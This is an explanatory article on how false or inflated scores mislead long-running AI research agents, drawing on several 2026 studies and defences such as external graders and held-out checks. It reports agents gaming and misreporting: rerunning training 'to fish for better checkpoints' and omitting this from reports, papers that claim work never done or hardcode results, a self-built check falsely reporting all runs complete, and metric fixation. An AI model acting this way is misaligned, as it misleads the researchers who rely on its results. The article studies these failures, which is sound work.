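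Reviewing a candidate by reading is cheap compared with training it. In the 936-agent study, the journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or about four cents each, although a review that traces data and runs code would cost more. Retraining is more expensive because it can take as long as the candidate's original run.

When a leader fails its review, the search should also retest its relatives. Many share its scoring code or leaked data, so if the search demotes only the leader, one of its children may take first place with the same fault.

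## What do false scores mean for research agents that run for days or weeks?

If a false score appears on the second day of a three-week run, the agent may spend the remaining weeks revising the candidate that received it. The agent may also drop sound approaches because they score worse, and record wrong conclusions that it uses to design later candidates. The final report may present the false score as the main result.

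There is little direct evidence that false scores damage long runs. Several of the best-documented long runs used scoring code that the agent could not change, so most of their recorded failures do not involve false scores.

### How soon the first false score arrives

Suppose again that each candidate has an independent 1% chance of a bug that puts it ahead of every sound candidate. It takes $1/0.01 = 100$ candidates on average to get the first one with such a bug. The table applies this rate to a one-week run at the speeds Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate for heavy tasks on one GPU and on eight.

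| Speed | Average wait for the first false score | Chance of one within the week | Average time left after it | GPU-hours in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a day, one GPU | 100 days | 7% | 0.2 days | 5 |
| 20 a day, one GPU | 5 days | 76% | 3.2 days | 77 |
| 160 a day, eight GPUs | 15 hours | Almost 100% | 6.4 days | About 1,220 |

In the last two columns, a week without a false score counts as zero. The waits are averages. Half of all runs would get their first false score sooner, within 69 candidates, which is about three and a half days at 20 candidates a day or ten hours at 160.

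In a run of fixed length, a faster search has more compute left after its first false score than a slower one does, about 16 times as much in this example. A greedy search would use nearly all of that compute on the candidate with the false score. The risk per candidate is the same at either speed, so both searches test the same number of sound candidates before the first false score.

These figures describe an agent that works at AIRA2's speed but, unlike AIRA2, scores its own work.

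### Lessons that outlive the candidate

Long runs need external memory because a language model can't hold weeks of history in a single prompt. AIRA2's agents, for example, communicate only through a shared central database.

If the scores in such a memory are false, the lessons drawn from them will be too. Suppose a candidate on the chatbot task lowers the learning rate and also introduces the text-label bug. A summary might record that the lower learning rate cut log-loss from 1.02 to 0.0. A later candidate that used a different idea to improve the score from 1.02 to 1.00 would then be recorded as a failure, and agents that read the notes would avoid the idea. Removing the buggy candidate from the ranking would leave both notes in place, so a proper repair also has to find every lesson that relied on its score. No one appears to have measured how far false lessons spread.

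*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on open scientific problems, describes a related error in a completion check. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the runs were complete, and built its checklist from the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs were missing, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews. Like a self-reported score, the check came from the same source as the work it was checking.

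### Twelve weeks at Amazon

The autoresearch loop comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose original experiments took five minutes each on one GPU. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of using the loop on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments across two systems. The retrieval system finds books that a customer is likely to buy next, and each of its 60 or more iterations took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The clustering system sorts books into a hierarchy of similar titles, and each of its more than 150 iterations took 6 to 52 minutes.

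In both the retrieval system and the clustering system, the agents could see the evaluator's output but could not change its code, so the five kinds of failure that Chandran and colleagues list are mostly unrelated to false scores. If the agents had computed their own scores, a 1% bug rate would have given the retrieval system a 45% chance of at least one false score and the clustering system a 78% chance.

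Many iterations produced no score. Crashes and other infrastructure faults affected 18% of the retrieval system's iterations. In one run of the clustering system, 11 iterations in a row failed before a person stepped in, because the evaluator could not process the larger output within ten minutes. Agents also kept making small changes to exhausted ideas and chose resource-intensive experiments without weighing the likely gain.

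Unlike the false lessons above, one lesson in the clustering system's instructions was correct, but the agent ignored it. The instructions said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) causes overfitting and that the agent should not test it again. The agent tested it at least six times anyway, which wasted compute. If the lesson had come from a false score, however, retesting could have helped to correct it.

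The failure most like a false score is what Chandran and colleagues call metric fixation. The clustering system's main metric measured how similar the books within a cluster are. The agent raised this number by creating more and smaller clusters, until many at the deeper levels held a single book. The evaluator calculated every score correctly, but the metric rewarded a hierarchy that nobody could use. Chandran and colleagues then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Across 15 runs, no candidate met all three of their usability criteria.

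Chandran and colleagues also added an agent, the Code Fixer, that corrects each training script before it runs. In its first deployment it fixed 14 bugs in one pass, and two of them were errors in the evaluation loop or in how the script combined its metrics. Agents therefore do write such bugs in production work, but one pass isn't enough to estimate how often. Amazon's fixed evaluator would have kept both bugs from affecting the ranking, although they could still have given the script wrong scores during training.

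Without that evaluator, a false score too high to beat would have made the loop reject every later script, because the loop keeps a new script only if it beats the best score so far by a set margin. Another agent, the Criticizer, suggests a new direction if the best score has risen by less than 8% over five iterations. Since the best score would no longer rise, the Criticizer would keep suggesting new directions, and the loop would spend 9 to 19 hours on each attempt before rejecting it. The Criticizer might notice the impossible score in the history, but the published design doesn't require it to check.

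With trusted scores, the retrieval system did improve. Its main measure is how often a customer's next purchase is among six recommended books. A version that engineers had spent four weeks tuning scored 3.79%. The improved version scored 6.90% on the best of 11 evaluation dates and averaged 6.18% across them, so its score is better described as 1.63 times the baseline than as the headline 1.82 times. The clustering system's score also doubled, from 0.348 to 0.735, but this is harder to interpret because the metric is easy to inflate. Both results come from past data, and tests with real customers were still under way.

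### Reports that claim more than the results show

Some long runs end in a written report, and the report can be wrong even if every score behind it is correct. In InnovationEval, the research organisation Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models, and compared their methods with one from a recent human-written paper that the agents had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count. This fell to 15% after they excluded out-of-scope gains and allowed for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

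Both agents claimed more than this, based on the nearly identical training runs described earlier. The runs' records show that both models knew the repetition would inflate their scores, and Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Claude Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. No metric bug was involved. Epoch AI found the problem by reading the records and checking each result, which takes up some of the human time that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

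*Into the Unknown* covers more agents and subjects. Lee and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, along with the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check by an automated judge. One paper can have several of these problems:

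| Problem | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

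Only the use of held-out data would directly corrupt a score that guides a search. Most of the other problems are gaps between the report and the recorded work. *Beyond fabrication* examined 53 reported numbers that lacked proper support. Of these, 47 did appear in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper credited its new method with a result from the baseline. Another took 1.57 from a line that recorded a running time in seconds and reported it as a measure of computational overhead. These errors resemble the extraction errors described earlier, but they occur when the agent writes the paper.

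The 114 failures are therefore not a count of false scores, and this kind of integrity check could easily miss a metric bug. For example, a paper that reported the chatbot script's log-loss of 0.0 would match both its code and its log.

These papers also don't show that longer runs cause dishonest reports. Agent-written papers that passed the integrity check came from runs with a median length of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. *Beyond fabrication* found that this link disappeared after accounting for which agent wrote the paper and on which task. The weaker agents tended to run for longer. Most of the runs lasted hours, so they don't show what happens over several weeks.

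An earlier study found the same kind of gap in computer science. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 papers with a simple framework called ResearchArena. They compared each paper with the code and result files behind it:

| Agent | Results or settings do not match the files | Experiments too limited | Work departs from the plan |
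|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% | 33% |

These failures also differ from false scores, because an experiment with one small dataset can have a correct score and still support only a weak conclusion. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the papers would be accepted at a leading conference.

An automated reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, close to the 5.42 it gave human submissions to one conference. When reviewers could also see the code and results, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. Someone who reads only the final report would therefore have trouble noticing a false result, whatever its cause.

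### Fork-and-flush

Fork-and-flush, a method from Microsoft Research, relies heavily on scores because it repeatedly discards everything except the highest-scoring branch. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (*Fork-and-Flush*, 2026) designed it after noticing that separate runs of the same agent get stuck at very different scores. On one programming problem, the best scores of eight runs ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and a lot more compute did not close the gaps. Each run mostly kept refining the kind of solution it had found early.

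The method works as follows:

1. Four agents start from nothing, and each receives about 6% of the total compute budget.
2. The agent with the highest score continues alone, and the method discards the other three.
3. After a third of the budget, four new agents start from copies of the leader's files. Their chat histories are empty, which frees them from the leader's earlier reasoning. The highest scorer again becomes the leader.
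4. The same step takes place after two-thirds of the budget, and the new leader continues until the budget runs out.

Each task has its own grading program, which computes every score and always gives the same files the same score. The agent can submit work for grading any number of times, but its own code has no part in computing the score. A silent bug like the one in the chatbot script therefore could not corrupt the scores used to choose which branch survives.

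If the method used self-reported scores, it would be unusually vulnerable to false ones. Over a full run it discards nine branches, which use about 54% of the budget. One false score among four branches would eliminate the other three and all their files, and the next four agents would start from copies of the false leader's files. Clearing the chat history would not help, because the bug is in the code, and a branch that fixed it would lose to any branch that still had it. Tree search keeps its neglected branches, so it can return to them after a later check.

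### Long runs with trusted scores

Cai and colleagues' results are also good evidence that long runs can work. Their experiments covered 13 tasks, such as packing shapes and scheduling jobs, with single runs of up to 107 hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one continuous run with the same total compute and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. Fork-and-flush had the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks.

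The reported results are the best scores from the same graders that guided the search. This is harmless on a packing task, because the grader measures the goal itself and the solution doesn't have to work on new data. A model can overfit its validation set on machine learning tasks, but AIRA2 still improved over 72 hours under external scoring.

Some systems also try to catch bad measurements during a run. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a different system from Karpathy's loop of the same name, reports that its system can diagnose unreliable measurements and then continue, revise or stop an experiment. Its evaluation recorded 5 problems for this system, compared with 11 to 27 for other automated research systems. That count covers problems in general, so it doesn't show how many false scores the system would catch.

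A final test on fresh data offers another defence. However late in the run it took place, it would show that the chatbot script's 0.0 was really something like 1.02. But it can't recover the time spent building on a false score. Suppose a greedy search tests 20 candidates a day for two weeks, and a false score takes the lead at the end of day 5. By the time a test exposes it on day 14, the search has made 180 candidates from the false leader. Some may be good models, and rescoring their saved predictions could identify them, but those corrected scores weren't available to guide the search. The best candidate from the part of the search guided by correct scores is at least nine days old.

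If a separate program had tested the leader at the end of each day, the search would have lost at most a day's work. Such a test needs few held-out examples to distinguish 0.0 from 1.02, and reporting only clear disagreements, as in Thresholdout, would keep those examples mostly useful for later tests. Chandran and colleagues took a similar precaution at Amazon when they retested an early design choice on a larger dataset before committing to it for later runs of the clustering system.

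### Research without a fixed metric

All of these defences require someone to define the score before the search begins, which much research doesn't allow. About half of the problems in *Into the Unknown* have no single number to improve. One is to find where a theory of plasma physics stops predicting the results of simulations. Another is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

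To answer such a question, the agent has to design the experiment, including the measurement. A person can't prepare a hidden scoring program because nobody yet knows exactly what it should calculate. The true answer is unknown, and there is no leaderboard to show that a result is too good to be true. If a bug makes the quantum algorithm appear to tolerate twice as much noise as it does, the result may be mistaken for a discovery.

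Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a signal other than a single number can guide a search, as long as it faithfully represents what the researchers want to study. Their protocol ensures that the signal is faithful only for tasks with a fixed metric and hidden labels.

Lee and colleagues replaced the metric with written conditions from the scientists, applied by an automated judge. This makes it possible to grade open-ended work, but the result depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge regraded the integrity of 30 papers and passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. With verdicts this uncertain, a judge can't be the only guide for a search, because the search would favour whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

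Human experts are the remaining option, but they are slow. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined two case studies. According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the researchers whose unpublished work they had tried to match rejected both of the agents' papers. Experts can give such a verdict at the end of a project, but they could hardly give one for each of several hundred candidates.

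Tests with known answers still help. Before an agent measures how much noise a new algorithm tolerates, it can run the same code on an older algorithm whose tolerance is already established. A wrong answer would reveal a faulty measurement before the search relies on it. Passing the test shows only that the code works on that case, not that the agent is measuring the right thing. The clustering system at Amazon was measuring the wrong thing, and people had to notice the problem.
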